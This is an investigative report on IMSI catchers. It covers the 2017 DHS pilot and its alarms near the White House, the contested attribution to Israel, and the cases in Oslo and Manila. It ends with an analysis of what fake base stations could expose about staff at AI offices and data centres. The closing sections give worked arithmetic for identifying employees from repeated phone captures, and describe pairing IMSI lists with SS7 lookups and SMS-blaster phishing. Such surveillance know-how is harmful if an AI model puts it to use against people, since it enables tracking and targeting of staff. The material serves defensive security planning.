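The FCC had formed a task force in the summer of 2014 to study illegal use of the devices. By April 2018 it had produced no report and no longer met regularly, according to Bajak. Gigi Sohn, a former adviser to the FCC's chairman, blamed a lack of political will to take on the intelligence agencies and police forces that themselves used the devices.

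### The 2017 pilot

DHS began its own trial on 18 January 2017, using ESD Overwatch, a system supplied by ESD America, the company that had raised the alarm in 2014. Mayer testified that the technology looked for towers with unusual characteristics, a method that can easily produce false alarms when towers are misconfigured or temporary.

The Washington Free Beacon first reported the trial in March 2017, in *Suspected Hack Attack Snagging Cell Phone Data Across D.C.* The outlet had seen an ESD Overwatch report that described "unlawful access" to a major operator's network to track subscribers on a large scale. One source said that sensors near the White House and the Pentagon had detected the activity, and that sensors elsewhere in the United States had detected it later.

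This accusation differs from the one that became famous, because someone who abuses an operator's network, for instance through SS7, doesn't need a transmitter in Washington. An intrusion into the network or a change made by the operator would also explain a pattern detected by sensors across the country better than a fake tower in a parked car would.

The length of the trial is unclear. DHS's press office told the Washington Free Beacon that it was a 90-day pilot, which would have ended in mid-April 2017. A DHS official who spoke anonymously to Bajak also described a 90-day trial. But in its letter of 22 May 2018, DHS said a "limited pilot project" ran from January to November 2017. These are probably the same project, because the starting month, place and purpose all match. DHS hasn't explained the difference. It may have extended the trial after the first 90 days, or counted the months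 it spent analyzing the recordings.

The dates affect how to interpret the alarms. Sensors that ran until November would have operated more than three times as long as sensors that stopped in April and collected roughly three times as many false alarms. DHS has not published the number of alarms either, so nobody outside the government can calculate a rate.

### What DHS wrote in March 2018

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to DHS on 17 November 2017 to ask whether the department had seen evidence of foreign IMSI catchers in the capital region, whether it had told Congress, and whether it could detect them (Wyden, 2017). Wyden's staff contact on the letter was Soghoian, who had doubted the CryptoPhone three years earlier.

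Christopher Krebs, acting head of the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), replied on 26 March 2018. NPPD was the part of DHS that became CISA later that year. The enclosed *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's November 17 2017 Letter* (Department of Homeland Security, 2018) states that NPPD had observed "anomalous activity" in the region that "appears to be consistent with" IMSI catchers, but had not validated it or attributed it to specific entities or devices.

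Wyden had asked about foreign devices, but NPPD answered about IMSI catchers in general. He had also asked whether DHS had informed any congressional committee, but NPPD replied that it had informed its "Federal partners". It added that it knew of similar activity outside the Washington area, also unvalidated. The answers don't mention the White House. In the cover letter, Krebs (2018) called malicious use of IMSI catchers "a real and growing risk", referring to the threat in general.

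NPPD also wrote that it knew of no current DHS capability to detect IMSI catchers, although a pilot of such detectors had ended only four months earlier. It probably wrote "current" because the pilot was over and the equipment had come from a contractor. Officials may also have thought the sensors hadn't performed well enough to count. NPPD wrote that DHS would need money to buy, deploy, operate and maintain a lasting capability, including the cost of staff. Connecticut Public (2018) reported instead that DHS couldn't locate the devices because it lacked funding, but DHS had not established that there were any devices to find.

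### The slides and the blocked nomination

DHS had told other federal agencies more than it told the public. On 6 February 2018, a DHS employee gave federal staff in McLean, Virginia, a presentation on mobile threats. The slides were unclassified, but DHS had marked them "For Official Use Only". In April, two Democratic and two Republican senators asked the department to publish them (Wyden, Gardner and colleagues, 2018).

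DHS did not, and on 10 May Wyden formally objected to the Senate considering Krebs's nomination as permanent head of NPPD. In *Nomination Objection*, Wyden (2018) promised to keep the objection in place until the slides were public. The two men met a week later, and Krebs wrote again on 22 May.

In this second letter, DHS confirmed that the sensors had picked up anomalous activity in places including the area near the White House. It repeated that NPPD had neither validated the activity nor attributed it to anyone. It also reported a finding that was not in the March letter. As Krebs understood it, law enforcement and counterintelligence agencies had investigated further and determined that "some detected signals were emanating from legitimate cell towers".

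Krebs was passing on other agencies' findings. "Some" could mean a few of the signals or nearly all, and he didn't say what the investigators had concluded about the rest. NPPD had no authority to investigate the signals itself, so "neither validated nor attributed" describes only what that office knew, and the FBI may have known more.

Krebs had ordered a review of the slides but decided to keep them restricted, because they were one employee's preliminary work and not a validated DHS assessment. That is a good reason not to present them as official findings, but a weaker one for withholding them, since DHS could have published them with the same warning. The letter ended with a request that Wyden let the nomination proceed, and the Senate confirmed Krebs in June. The slides don't seem to have become public.

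### How the findings grew in the retelling

News coverage often described suspicious signals as actual devices. The Register's *Hold the phone* (2018) reported in its headline that someone had spotted fake cell towers "slurping comms" in Washington. The Washington Times (2018) called the results a "discovery" and reported that DHS couldn't tell who was operating the devices. Bajak more carefully wrote of "suspected" devices.

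The Daily Herald's *Officials*, a story on the May letter, had a headline about signs of sophisticated spying near the White House. The article included DHS's cautions, but it reported that some signals "may have been" coming from legitimate towers, while Krebs had written that investigators determined that some were.

The same article probably mixed up two sets of tests. It listed places where ESD America had detected signs of IMSI catchers, including the White House, FBI headquarters, the Senate, the Pentagon and the Russian embassy. It described these as results of DHS tests over the past three years, but the DHS pilot had lasted less than one year. ESD America had declined to discuss its work for the US government and mentioned testing for corporate and foreign government clients, so the list seems to come from the company's private surveys.

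Members of Congress then presented the list as a DHS finding. At a House hearing that month, Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson cited press reports that the DHS pilot had found rogue cell sites near the White House, FBI headquarters and the Pentagon. Representative Don Beyer said it had identified "several rogue cell-site simulators" near the White House and the Pentagon. In its letters, DHS named only the White House and did not give a number of devices. Even the National Security Archive, which publishes the letters, introduces them by describing a network of IMSI catchers found in 2014 and rediscovered in 2017.

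### The hearing and the law

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held the hearing on 27 June 2018. DHS declined to send a witness and briefed members privately the week before. Nobody from the FBI testified either, so none of the witnesses could speak for the pilot or the investigation that followed.

Mayer, chief technologist of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau from 2015 to 2017, knew of no case in which a law enforcement or regulatory agency had tracked down one of the devices. The Justice Department had not prosecuted anyone for operating one. Mayer's former job makes him a good witness on regulatory cases, but he might not have known about a secret counterintelligence case.

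Charles Clancy, a Virginia Tech professor who had worked at the National Security Agency, thought investigators could fairly easily distinguish expensive police and military devices from cheap ones built on open-source software. That might identify the type of equipment, but a foreign service could use either. He and Mayer thought protecting phones was more promising than hunting for devices one at a time.

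The FCC has authorized some IMSI catchers for sale since 2011, but Krebs explained that sellers may market them only to government public safety and law enforcement officials. State and local agencies must coordinate with the FBI before acquiring or using one. According to Mayer, buyers must also sign a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI. At the time, the federal government owned more than 400 IMSI catchers, and at least 73 state and local agencies had them.

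Permission to buy the equipment doesn't include permission to transmit. Phone companies hold exclusive licenses for the frequencies that IMSI catchers use. Federal agencies are exempt from the licensing requirement, but state and local police are not. Mayer therefore argued that police departments violate the Communications Act whenever they use the devices, even with a warrant. He asked Congress to legalize police use and to require warrants for it.

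The sales limits don't stop a foreign intelligence service from bringing in its own equipment. Mayer testified that illegal devices were easy to find on the black market, and the Washington Post had reported in 2014 that a skilled hobbyist could build one for less than $1,500. Enforcement seems to have been weak. An FCC spokesman told Bajak that the agency's only role was to certify that the devices didn't interfere with other equipment, though two months later the FCC told the Daily Herald that it "strenuously enforces" its rules against unauthorized use of licensed frequencies.

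### Politico's report

On 12 September 2019, Politico reported that the US government had concluded within the previous two years that Israel was "most likely" behind the devices near the White House and at other sensitive places in Washington, according to a summary in Israel Hayom's *Israel most likely behind wiretapping near the White House* (2019). Politico's sources were three former senior officials who, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, had "knowledge of the matter". One of them thought the aim was to spy on President Trump and the people around him.

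Lippman (2019), in *Israel accused of planting mysterious spy devices near the White House*, reported that the FBI and other agencies had reached their conclusion through a detailed forensic analysis. The FBI's counterintelligence division usually leads this kind of work. One former official said investigators examine the devices to learn where their parts came from, how old they are and who had access to them. Another said investigators can often work out who has been collecting the data. The analysis also led the agencies to think China, another suspect, was unlikely to be responsible.

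If this account is accurate, the FBI would have needed the hardware itself, because the radio sensors used in the DHS pilot can't reveal the age of a transmitter's parts.

The former officials mostly described how investigators normally do such work. They did not disclose which parts or records pointed to Israel, how many devices the FBI had examined, or where and when it had found them. It is unclear whether these devices caused the alarms in the DHS pilot. The overall conclusion was that Israel was "most likely" responsible, though one official said this was "pretty clear".

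Some of the supporting arguments are weaker than the forensic claim. Lippman reported that suspicion fell on Israel partly because few countries have the ability or the budget to plant such devices, but he also wrote that sophisticated hobbyists can build IMSI catchers. A former official recalled Israeli counterparts repeating phrases that, as far as he knew, had appeared only in unpublished drafts of speeches. This may be a sign of spying, but someone could have obtained the drafts in many ways that don't involve a phone.

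Israel denied the report. An embassy spokesman called the allegations "absolute nonsense". According to DW's *Trump accepts Israeli denial of spying on US* (2019), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called them "a complete fabrication" and said he had forbidden spying in the United States. Norman (2019), in *Israel blasts report it planted spy devices near White House*, quoted another response calling the story "fake news spiced with anti-Semitism". These denials are weak evidence against the report because a government would probably deny such an operation whether or not it had happened. Daniel Benjamin, a former State Department counterterrorism coordinator, recalled telling a head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that their conversation was over after the man assured him that Israel didn't spy on the United States.

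Lawfare's *Today's Headlines and Commentary* reported that Trump said "anything is possible" but that he would find the attribution to Israel hard to believe. His doubt carries some weight because he could have asked the FBI what it had found, but he didn't refer to any findings. One of the former officials said that the administration had not even privately scolded Israel, which could mean that it wanted to avoid a dispute with an ally or that it found the evidence unconvincing. The FBI declined to comment.

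The Politico story doesn't contradict Krebs's letters, because Krebs wrote only about what NPPD had validated and attributed. The FBI might have reached its conclusion before May 2018 and kept it secret, or reached it later.

### Other explanations

Several explanations could be true at once, because DHS reported "activity" and never tied it to a single source.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
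|---|---|---|
| Genuine cell towers | Investigators traced some of the signals to them, according to DHS | DHS gave no number |
| US agencies using the devices lawfully | Many federal and local agencies own them | No agency has said that it caused any of the alarms |
| Israeli intelligence | Three former officials described an FBI-led analysis | They gave no details of the evidence, and Israel denies it |
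| Another country's intelligence service | Turner said every embassy "worth their salt" has a device | He sold security services and published no proof |
| Criminals | The equipment is cheap | Clancy thought they rarely had the means to link IMSIs to people |
| Abuse of an operator's network | A DHS contractor reported it in 2017 | It wouldn't explain a fake tower near the White House |

The possibility that the devices were used lawfully deserves more attention than it received in 2018. Gizmodo noted that the FBI, the US Marshals and the Secret Service use IMSI catchers, and according to the American Civil Liberties Union, Washington's police do too. The Secret Service guards the White House, so a device near the building could well have belonged to the agency. DHS had reported the activity to other federal agencies, which could have checked whether they were responsible. But an agency running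 a secret operation might not have told NPPD, and NPPD might not have been free to tell Wyden.

For any one unexplained alarm from the pilot, a genuine tower or an American agency seems at least as likely a cause as a foreign spy. Politico's report makes it more likely that a foreign service had placed some devices in the city, because three former officials gave consistent accounts and one described evidence that only physical devices could provide. However, all three may have learned of the conclusion from the same briefing or document, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than that of three independent witnesses. The attribution to Israel is credible, but outsiders can't test it.

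### What officials have disclosed since

On 25 November 2019, ten weeks after the Politico story, CISA's *Location Detection of Rogue Base Stations* again described anomalous activity near the White House that "appeared to be consistent with" rogue equipment, but it did not name a suspect.

Jonathan Rudenberg asked DHS for documents about the pilot in March 2017. In May, in *ESD Overwatch (DHS)*, Rudenberg (2017) also asked for the pilot's reports, plans and contracts. The public log of these requests shows acknowledgments and a processing update but no released records.

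In December 2024, Wyden and Schmitt (2024) published questions that Wyden's staff had put to the Pentagon about a DHS presentation from September 2017. One slide named Russia, China, Israel and Iran as the main countries reportedly using other nations' telecommunications systems to exploit US subscribers. The presentation was about SS7, not IMSI catchers, so it isn't official support for Politico's story. The Pentagon replied that it couldn't assess the slide without the underlying data.

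Senators kept pressing DHS to be more open about phone network security, most recently in a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) released in November 2025. The 2022 report that CISA refused to give Wyden concerns surveillance through SS7, according to the questions that Wyden and Schmitt published. It is therefore unlikely to show who was transmitting near the White House.

No US agency appears to have published the number or exact locations of the pilot's alarms, the sensors' false positive rate, or the share of signals that investigators traced to genuine towers. No agency has confirmed on the record that the FBI recovered a device. The most useful disclosure would be a list of the alarms with the investigators' finding for each. It would show how often the sensors were right, even if it left out suspects' names.

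## Devices found near government buildings in other countries

The evidence from Norway and the Philippines is firmer than that from Washington, where alarms never led to a device that anyone outside the government could examine. In Oslo, outside experts checked a newspaper's alarms against phone companies' records, and police later seized a device from a man who had driven past the prime minister's office. In Manila, police seized a device near the election commission.

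### Oslo, 2014: alarms but no device

On 12 December 2014, the newspaper Aftenposten reported fake base stations at six places in central Oslo, including two near parliament and two near the prime minister's residence. According to Aftenposten's *Secret surveillance in Oslo*, reporters spent six weeks carrying a CryptoPhone, the type of phone used in that year's private survey of Washington. It made 50,000 measurements and flagged 122 events as highly suspicious. Two security companies then searched with more precise equipment and concluded that someone was very probably operating IMSI catchers.

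Officials took the story seriously at first. The director of Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) said the results were probably credible, according to The Local's *Norway seeks answers over mobile bugging* (2014). An NSM department head told Aftenposten that his staff had also picked up signals from IMSI catchers in the city center, but said it was too early to know how many there were.

Nobody seized a device. The security companies said they could locate a signal to within about 50 meters, but only the police could search the buildings there. The Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic intelligence agency, opened an investigation on 14 December into whether a foreign state was responsible.

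PST rejected the newspaper's findings in March 2015 (NewsinEnglish.no, *PST rejects mobile surveillance report*, 2015) and again in June. It closed the case on 2 July, concluding that the material contained "no evidence of fake base stations or IMSI catchers having been used".

The most detailed public analysis is *An investigation into the claims of IMSI catchers use in Oslo* (2015), which PST commissioned from Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute. PST gave the researchers the operators' answers about how they had set up their networks. Aftenposten had asked two operators for comment, but neither could say whether it knew of fake base stations, and one refused to meet the newspaper's reporters.

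Simula first examined measurements by Delma, a British security firm that had worked on the newspaper's survey. Delma's equipment had raised 60 alarms, but many were repeats, which left 43 separate cases. Simula found that 36 of them were consistent with normal networks:

- In 25 cases, two cells had used the same radio channel within a short time. The operators confirmed that they reused channels in the same area.
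- In two cases, the same cell number had appeared on two operators' networks. Both operators confirmed that they had cells with those numbers there.
- In seven cases, a cell's ranking had changed unexpectedly. In one of them, the operator made phones rank the cell low until they had seen it for 300 seconds. Delma's equipment had seen it for 308 seconds when the ranking jumped.
- One cell had appeared for only 11 minutes, but cells came and went in the recordings 227 times.
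- One operator's cell had listed another operator's cells as neighbors, which was normal because the two had a roaming agreement.

The other seven cases were harder to explain. In the most suspicious one, on 22 December, the equipment connected to a cell that didn't belong to the operator and then lost service. Simula used two readings 19 seconds apart to calculate a value that the cell should have been broadcasting. The results were 35 and 51, but the value should have stayed nearly constant, and the standard allows only even numbers. A fake tower couldn't have caused that, so Simula suspected the measuring equipment. In another case, the equipment recorded an area code while it had no signal, which should be impossible.

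All 122 of the CryptoPhone's events occurred because the phone's modem was active while its operating system wasn't sending data. This could be a sign that someone has hacked the modem, but Simula thought it was normal behavior. The manufacturer recommended looking for IMSI catchers with the signs checked in the Washington survey, but Aftenposten had left those signs out.

Simula concluded that the data didn't make a compelling case for fake base stations, but that such measurements can't rule them out. PST was less cautious in June, when it said there were no illegal listening devices in the area (Fox News, *Norwegian security probes conclude no eavesdropping found in central Oslo*).

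Aftenposten stood by its story. The Local reported that Delma's chief executive called the data "pure espionage" and that Karsten Nohl, whose group had published the tables for breaking 2G encryption, also thought the data looked like the work of an IMSI catcher. Simula's explanation is more convincing for most of the alarms because it draws on information from the operators that the newspaper didn't have. But PST had commissioned the report, and some people suspected PST of running the devices.

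The most useful check therefore came from the EOS Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees Norway's intelligence services. According to its *Annual Report 2015* (2016), members inspected PST's own IMSI catchers and met the phone companies, and the committee's technical expert reviewed the case file. The committee found no unlawful use by PST in the city center and no reason to criticize the technical basis for closing the case. PST's conclusion, as the committee quotes it, doesn't mention the signals NSM had reported.

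Some lawful devices may also have been transmitting without the telecoms regulator's knowledge. The regulator told Aftenposten that it had received one notice of an IMSI catcher in 2014, which came from NSM, not from PST or the police, according to The Local's *Norway police broke law with fake mobile receivers* (2015). Notices increased sharply after Aftenposten's first story.

Aftenposten also reported that the fake base stations had gone silent soon after it published. Their owner might have switched them off, but the silence is weak evidence because Delma recorded its most suspicious cell ten days after publication.

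### Oslo, 2023: a spying charge that became a fraud conviction

Equipment guarding government buildings in Oslo picked up unusual radio signals. Investigators matched the signals to security camera footage of a rental car that had been near the prime minister's office and the defense ministry, according to *Oslo IMSI-Catcher Arrest*, an article on the telecoms fraud news site Commsrisk. On 8 September 2023, police arrested the driver, a 25-year-old Malaysian who described himself as a student.

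Police seized an IMSI catcher and several data storage devices. The Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) treated the case as espionage, and a court ordered the suspect held in pre-trial detention for four weeks. A Norwegian broadcaster reported that investigators had initially assumed he was working for another country (Associated Press, 2023).

Two weeks after the arrest, PST announced that the suspicion of spying had clearly weakened and that of organized crime had become much stronger. Økokrim, the police agency for economic crime, took over and found that the same equipment had been used in Bergen, about 300 km away, to send texts with links to fake banking websites.

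Oslo District Court sentenced the man to three years in prison and found that he belonged to an organized criminal group. Priezkalns reports in *3 Years in Prison for Fraudster Who Drove SMS-Blasting IMSI-Catcher around Norway* that the device had sent almost 245,000 texts, which led to 103 frauds, or about one for every 2,400 texts. Økokrim had asked for six years and was considering an appeal.

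The texts had gone out for 23 days, from 17 August to 8 September, and police seem not to have connected them to a transmitter before the arrest. Operators can't block or easily trace such texts because the messages never pass through their networks. Commsrisk's *Thousands Tricked Into Revealing Banking Details by Smishing IMSI-Catcher Driven around Norway* argues that the scheme would probably have lasted much longer if the driver hadn't circled near protected buildings.

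If that is right, the place of discovery was misleading. The detectors are at government buildings, so any device they find will be near one, whatever its purpose. Suppose that 90 of 100 devices in a city belong to fraudsters and 10 to spies, and that every spy but only a third of the fraudsters drives past the government quarter. The detectors would then find 30 fraudsters' devices and 10 spies' devices, so only a quarter of the devices found would belong to spies.

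### Manila, 2025: an espionage case without a verdict

On 29 April 2025, less than two weeks before the Philippine midterm elections, agents of the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) arrested a Chinese man with a Macau passport near the election commission. According to Radio Free Asia's *Philippines arrests Chinese man for operating surveillance device near voting agency*, the NBI said that it was his third visit there and that his vehicle had passed the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice, the tax bureau, the US embassy and Villamor Air Base.

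Agents seized an IMSI catcher from the vehicle and sent it for forensic examination. *NBI*, a report by the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN, quotes the bureau's spokesman, Ferdinand Lavin, as saying that another operator had handed over the equipment a few days earlier and that the two men didn't know each other by name. Lavin thought a large, highly compartmentalized group was behind them. Prosecutors considered charges under the 1941 espionage law and the 2012 cybercrime law.

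Lavin told a Senate inquiry that the device had collected 5,000 subscriber identities from government offices and passers-by. Talabucon (2025), in *China-linked spy gear intercepted in manila harvested 5,000 mobile indentities, nbi says*, reports that the NBI was still seeking court permission to examine the computer that held the data. It isn't clear how the bureau arrived at the number, so it is best treated as an allegation until the forensic results are presented.

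Even if the number is right, it isn't large. The device in Norway sent an average of about 10,700 texts a day. Lavin put the Manila device's range at 500 meters to 3 km, an area that should contain many more than 5,000 phones in such a crowded city. The Manila device may have run only briefly, reached only some phones, or had a shorter range than Lavin said.

China's foreign ministry said China had no interest in interfering in Philippine elections, and its embassy called the accusation "heinous". These denials are weak evidence, as was Israel's denial in the Washington case. The election commission's chairman said the voting machines weren't connected to anything, so the device isn't evidence of vote tampering.

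No verdict has been reported so far. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism reported in October 2025 that all of the country's espionage cases were still pending, according to a source at the NBI. Authorities had charged at least 13 Chinese nationals that year, mostly for gathering images of ports, ships and military sites. These cases make it more plausible that China was spying in the Philippines, but they don't show what this man was doing.

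A verdict might not settle that question either. The 1941 law covers information useful to an enemy in wartime, so a judge could find that it doesn't apply to lists of phones collected in peacetime. A conviction for cybercrime alone could show that he used the device illegally but not that he worked for a foreign government.

### How to tell a spy from a fraudster

The hardware may not reveal its user's purpose. *FS.67 SMS Blasters Briefing Paper* (2019), from the mobile industry trade association GSMA, explains that SMS blasters capture phones in much the same way as other IMSI catchers but are optimized to text as many phones as possible. The commercial device examined in the Devilray study could both collect identities and send texts. Investigators therefore have to look at how someone used the equipment.

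| Evidence | Expected from a spy | Expected from a fraudster | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Returns to particular buildings | Covers crowded areas, perhaps in several cities | Government offices are often in busy city centers |
| Time in one place | Long or repeated stays, perhaps timed to meetings | Moves on once most phones nearby have received a text | Traffic and parking can also keep a car in one place |
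| Messages | None, or a few to chosen people | Thousands of nearly identical texts | Police may seize the device before it sends any |
| Stored data | Identities with times and places, or a list of targets | Message texts and links to false websites | An SMS blaster may also record identities |

Mass texts are the strongest of these signs that a device is not being used for spying, because a spy who wants to go unnoticed has little reason to send them. The absence of mass texts is weaker evidence that a device is being used for spying. The espionage case in Oslo began with a route and a radio signal, and collapsed once investigators learned about the fraud.

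Repeated visits can also help a spy, who can compare the lists of identities collected each time. Suppose a device collects 5,000 identities on each of three visits to an office, and 300 of them belong to staff who are there every time. If each passer-by on the first list has a 2 percent chance of being there on any later visit, only about two of the 4,700 will be on all three lists. The spy would then have a list made up almost entirely of staff phones. A fraudster gains little from texting the same people again, though the crowd on a busy street changes from hour to hour.

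The three visits to Manila's election commission fit spying better than a single pass would, but they would be more suspicious if they came at the start of three working days than if they all came in one afternoon. Several places on the NBI's list are also close together in central Manila, so a driver looking for crowds could easily pass them.

The change of operators fits both espionage and fraud. A spy service might keep its people from knowing one another, and Commsrisk describes fraud gangs that hire drivers who know too little to incriminate anyone else. Such gangs were already active in the Philippines. In January 2025, three months before the Manila arrest, police detained a Malaysian man accused of leading a syndicate that supplied IMSI catchers for text scams, according to Technobaboy's *Malaysian national arrested for supplying IMSI catchers used in text scams* (2025).

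The NBI's reported allegations concern collecting identities, not sending texts. If the forensic examination confirms that the device sent no texts and finds that its user recorded when and where each phone appeared, spying would be the much better explanation. The public evidence so far leans toward spying, but it isn't much stronger than the evidence Norwegian police had when they suspected the wrong crime.

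Officials have also attributed some devices found in ordinary traffic to text fraud. Malaysian police estimated that one gang with two cars reached about 32,000 people a day around Kuala Lumpur, according to Commsrisk's *Malaysian Police Arrest Four SMS Blaster Smishers*. On 19 January 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator found two more vehicles with fake base stations and said it believed they were for sending fraudulent texts, according to Newswav's *MCMC shuts down devices used in SMS scams*. A British court convicted a man over a similar operation, according to the City of London Police's *Man jailed for role in “SMS Blaster” fraud operation*.

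These cases can't show how common spying is, because fraud comes to light more easily. Thousands of people receive a suspicious text, and some have their bank accounts emptied. Someone who only collects phone identities leaves victims with nothing to report, and an intelligence service that catches a foreign spy may keep the discovery secret.

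## What staff phones expose at AI offices and data centers

As of early December 2026, no public report documents an IMSI catcher near an AI company's office or data center. Any account of what one could reveal there is therefore inferred from how the devices work and from cases elsewhere. Attempts may have gone unreported, since probably few companies monitor for fake base stations, and one that found a device would have little reason to announce it.

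The best-known close-access case at an AI company, meaning one that required physical proximity to the target, involved a microphone. In October 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), and OpenAI dismissed him. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) described the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. These are allegations, but a microphone in an executive meeting room could record conversations that an IMSI catcher in the street can't.

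### What an observer could learn

An IMSI catcher outside an AI office would record IMSIs and the times they appeared. Comparing records from several days would distinguish the people who work there from those who happened to be nearby. The times can show when shifts change, how many people stay overnight, and whether a team has started working weekends, which might hint at an approaching release.

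Visitors are harder to pick out from passers-by unless they have a foreign SIM. An observer who has also recorded phones at another site, such as a supplier's office, could look for phones that appear at both, which might reveal a business relationship before either company announces it.

A single IMSI catcher outside an office can't show where staff travel. If a phone disappears for a week, the observer learns only that it wasn't at the office. Finding out where it went would take another capture in the right place, such as an airport, or access to the SS7 signalling network. The office capture would already supply the IMSI, which an SS7 attacker otherwise has to look up first.

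The list of IMSIs contains no names or phone numbers, but an attacker who already has staff phone numbers, for example from a leaked contact list, could use SS7 to find the matching IMSIs and confirm who works at the site. Phone numbers are also useful for phishing and for stealing login codes sent by text. *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, 2026) describes a group that stole such codes from inside phone companies. An SMS blaster could send everyone in a building a false request to reset a work password without needing their numbers.

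The list may be most useful for identifying people with no public link to the company. Many researchers name their employer online, but a night cleaner or cooling technician may not. RAND, a US research organization, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that attackers can gain access through any service that can enter a room containing a sensitive device. It cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank to install devices that record typing on its computers.

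### What a fake tower can't collect

AI companies usually most want to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A fake tower can't collect them because it communicates with phones, and the weights are on servers. RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more, and that many experts thought it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through the faint signals that computers give off. A fake tower also can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, and it normally can't intercept calls or texts unless the phone accepts 2G.

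Research ideas are easier to leak because they are small. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, that a few lines of code, a diagram or a short technical conversation can convey a valuable technique. A page of notes might take up 5 kilobytes, one 200-millionth of a terabyte.

A phone could pick up a conversation in the room through its microphone, but only if someone had installed spyware on it. An IMSI catcher doesn't do that by itself, but it could help an attacker decide whose phone is worth infecting.

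### Three captures outside one office

Suppose that an office has 400 staff, each with one phone and each present on 80 percent of days. Another 5,000 phones pass the building regularly, and each is there on 10 percent of days. If an observer captures every phone in range on *n* separate days, the number of phones on all *n* lists should be about

400 × 0.8ⁿ staff and 5,000 × 0.1ⁿ others.

| Captures | Staff phones on every list | Other phones on every list | Share belonging to staff |
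|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 500 | 39% |
| 2 | 256 | 50 | 84% |
| 3 | 205 | 5 | 98% |
| 4 | 164 | 0.5 | 99.7% |

Each extra capture multiplies the ratio of staff to others by eight, because a staff member is eight times as likely to be there on a given day, but it also drops a fifth of the remaining staff. An observer who wanted a more complete list could make ten captures and keep every phone that appeared in at least five. That list would contain about 397 of the 400 staff and 8 others.

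Missing some phones makes the list shorter but no less accurate. If the device caught a random 70 percent of the phones present each time, three captures would leave about 70 staff phones and only one or two others.

Concealed identities would also shorten the list. The observer couldn't match SUCIs across days, so the device would first have to force those phones down to 4G. The predictable temporary identifiers that Pogorelec described wouldn't help the observer much, because a phone would register many times between visits.

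The assumption most likely to be wrong is that everyone else is passing by. If the office shares its building with a company whose 60 employees also come in on 80 percent of days, about 31 of them would be on all three lists, and the staff share would fall to 85 percent. Alarms and payment terminals with their own SIM cards would also appear every time, but the observer could recognize them because they are still there at 3 a.m.

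A longer visit could replace several short ones. Suppose the device captures phones twice in one day, four hours apart, and 95 percent of the staff present but only 5 percent of the passers-by are still there for the second capture. About 304 staff phones and 25 others would be on both lists, so 92 percent of the repeated phones would belong to staff. The device would have to transmit at both times or stay nearby all day, giving a detector or guard more chances to notice it.

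### If staff switch their phones off

If all staff switched off their phones before coming within range, the list after three captures would contain only the 5 other phones and would be useless.

A small group of staff who never switch off their phones is much more exposed than a large group who sometimes forget. Suppose that 360 staff always switch off and 40 never do. Three captures would then find about 20 of those 40, along with the 5 non-staff phones, so 80 percent of the list would still be staff. If instead all 400 switch off but each forgets on one working day in ten, the overall rate is the same, but each phone would be visible on only 8 percent of days, less often than a passer-by's. The list would then contain an average of 0.2 staff phones and 5 others.

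Staff would also have to switch off their phones well before they reach the lobby, because investigators put the range of the device seized in Manila at 500 meters or more.

The observer could respond by moving farther away, for example to the nearest train station, but other people use the station regularly too. If 2,000 other commuters used it on 80 percent of days, about 1,024 of them would be on all three lists along with the 205 staff, so only a sixth of the people on all three would be staff. This assumes that all staff use the station. If some drive or cycle, the share would be even smaller.

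### A city office and a remote data center

Staff at a remote data center are easier to identify because fewer bystanders are nearby. Suppose the site has 100 staff and 200 passing phones, with the same attendance as before. One capture would collect about 80 staff phones and 20 others, so 80 percent of the list would be staff. At the city office, it took two captures to reach a similar share. If only one road leads to the site, staff would also have no crowd of commuters to blend into.

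Shift work makes the captures harder to combine. If four crews cover the site around the clock, each person is there about a quarter of the time. The chance that three captures at random times all include a given person is then less than 2 percent, so on average only one or two of the 100 staff would appear on all three lists. The observer would instead have to look for phones that arrive together, which could reveal who works on which crew.

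A fake tower is also easier to notice in a remote place, because there are few genuine cells nearby and a guard is more likely to spot an unfamiliar vehicle. In a city, a vehicle draws less attention and there are many more cells to check. An odd cell can still stand out there. The one beside the immigration building near Seattle used six channels, while no other base station in that survey used more than three, according to Design World.

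An unfamiliar cell stands out only to someone who monitors the local cells and knows which ones are normally there. Even then, a detector may miss it, as Oh and colleagues showed. Coverage at a remote site may also be weak, which would make it easier for a fake cell to offer the strongest signal.

A site's own equipment can look like an IMSI catcher in a survey of either place. Office towers often have indoor antennas that carry the public networks, and a data center may run a private 4G or 5G network for maintenance staff and sensors. A private cell can look suspicious because it may be missing from public databases, use an unfamiliar operator code and turn away any phone without the right SIM. During construction, an operator may also bring in a temporary cell. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an unfamiliar signal must come from their own building's system.

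### What security proposals say about phones

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to research ideas.

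| Level | To protect weights (RAND, 2024) | To protect research ideas (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login codes by text or app are acceptable | No measures specific to phones |
| 2 | Physical security keys for access to the weights | The company manages phones that can reach sensitive systems |
| 3 | Regular searches of the premises for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | No personal devices for AI research |
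| 4 | No phones near the weights, and restrictions on phones near the company network | Personal phones stay outside secure areas |

At level 1, a stolen text code could be one step toward the weights. After the change at level 2, the code alone isn't enough for that step, although it could still open an employee's personal accounts.

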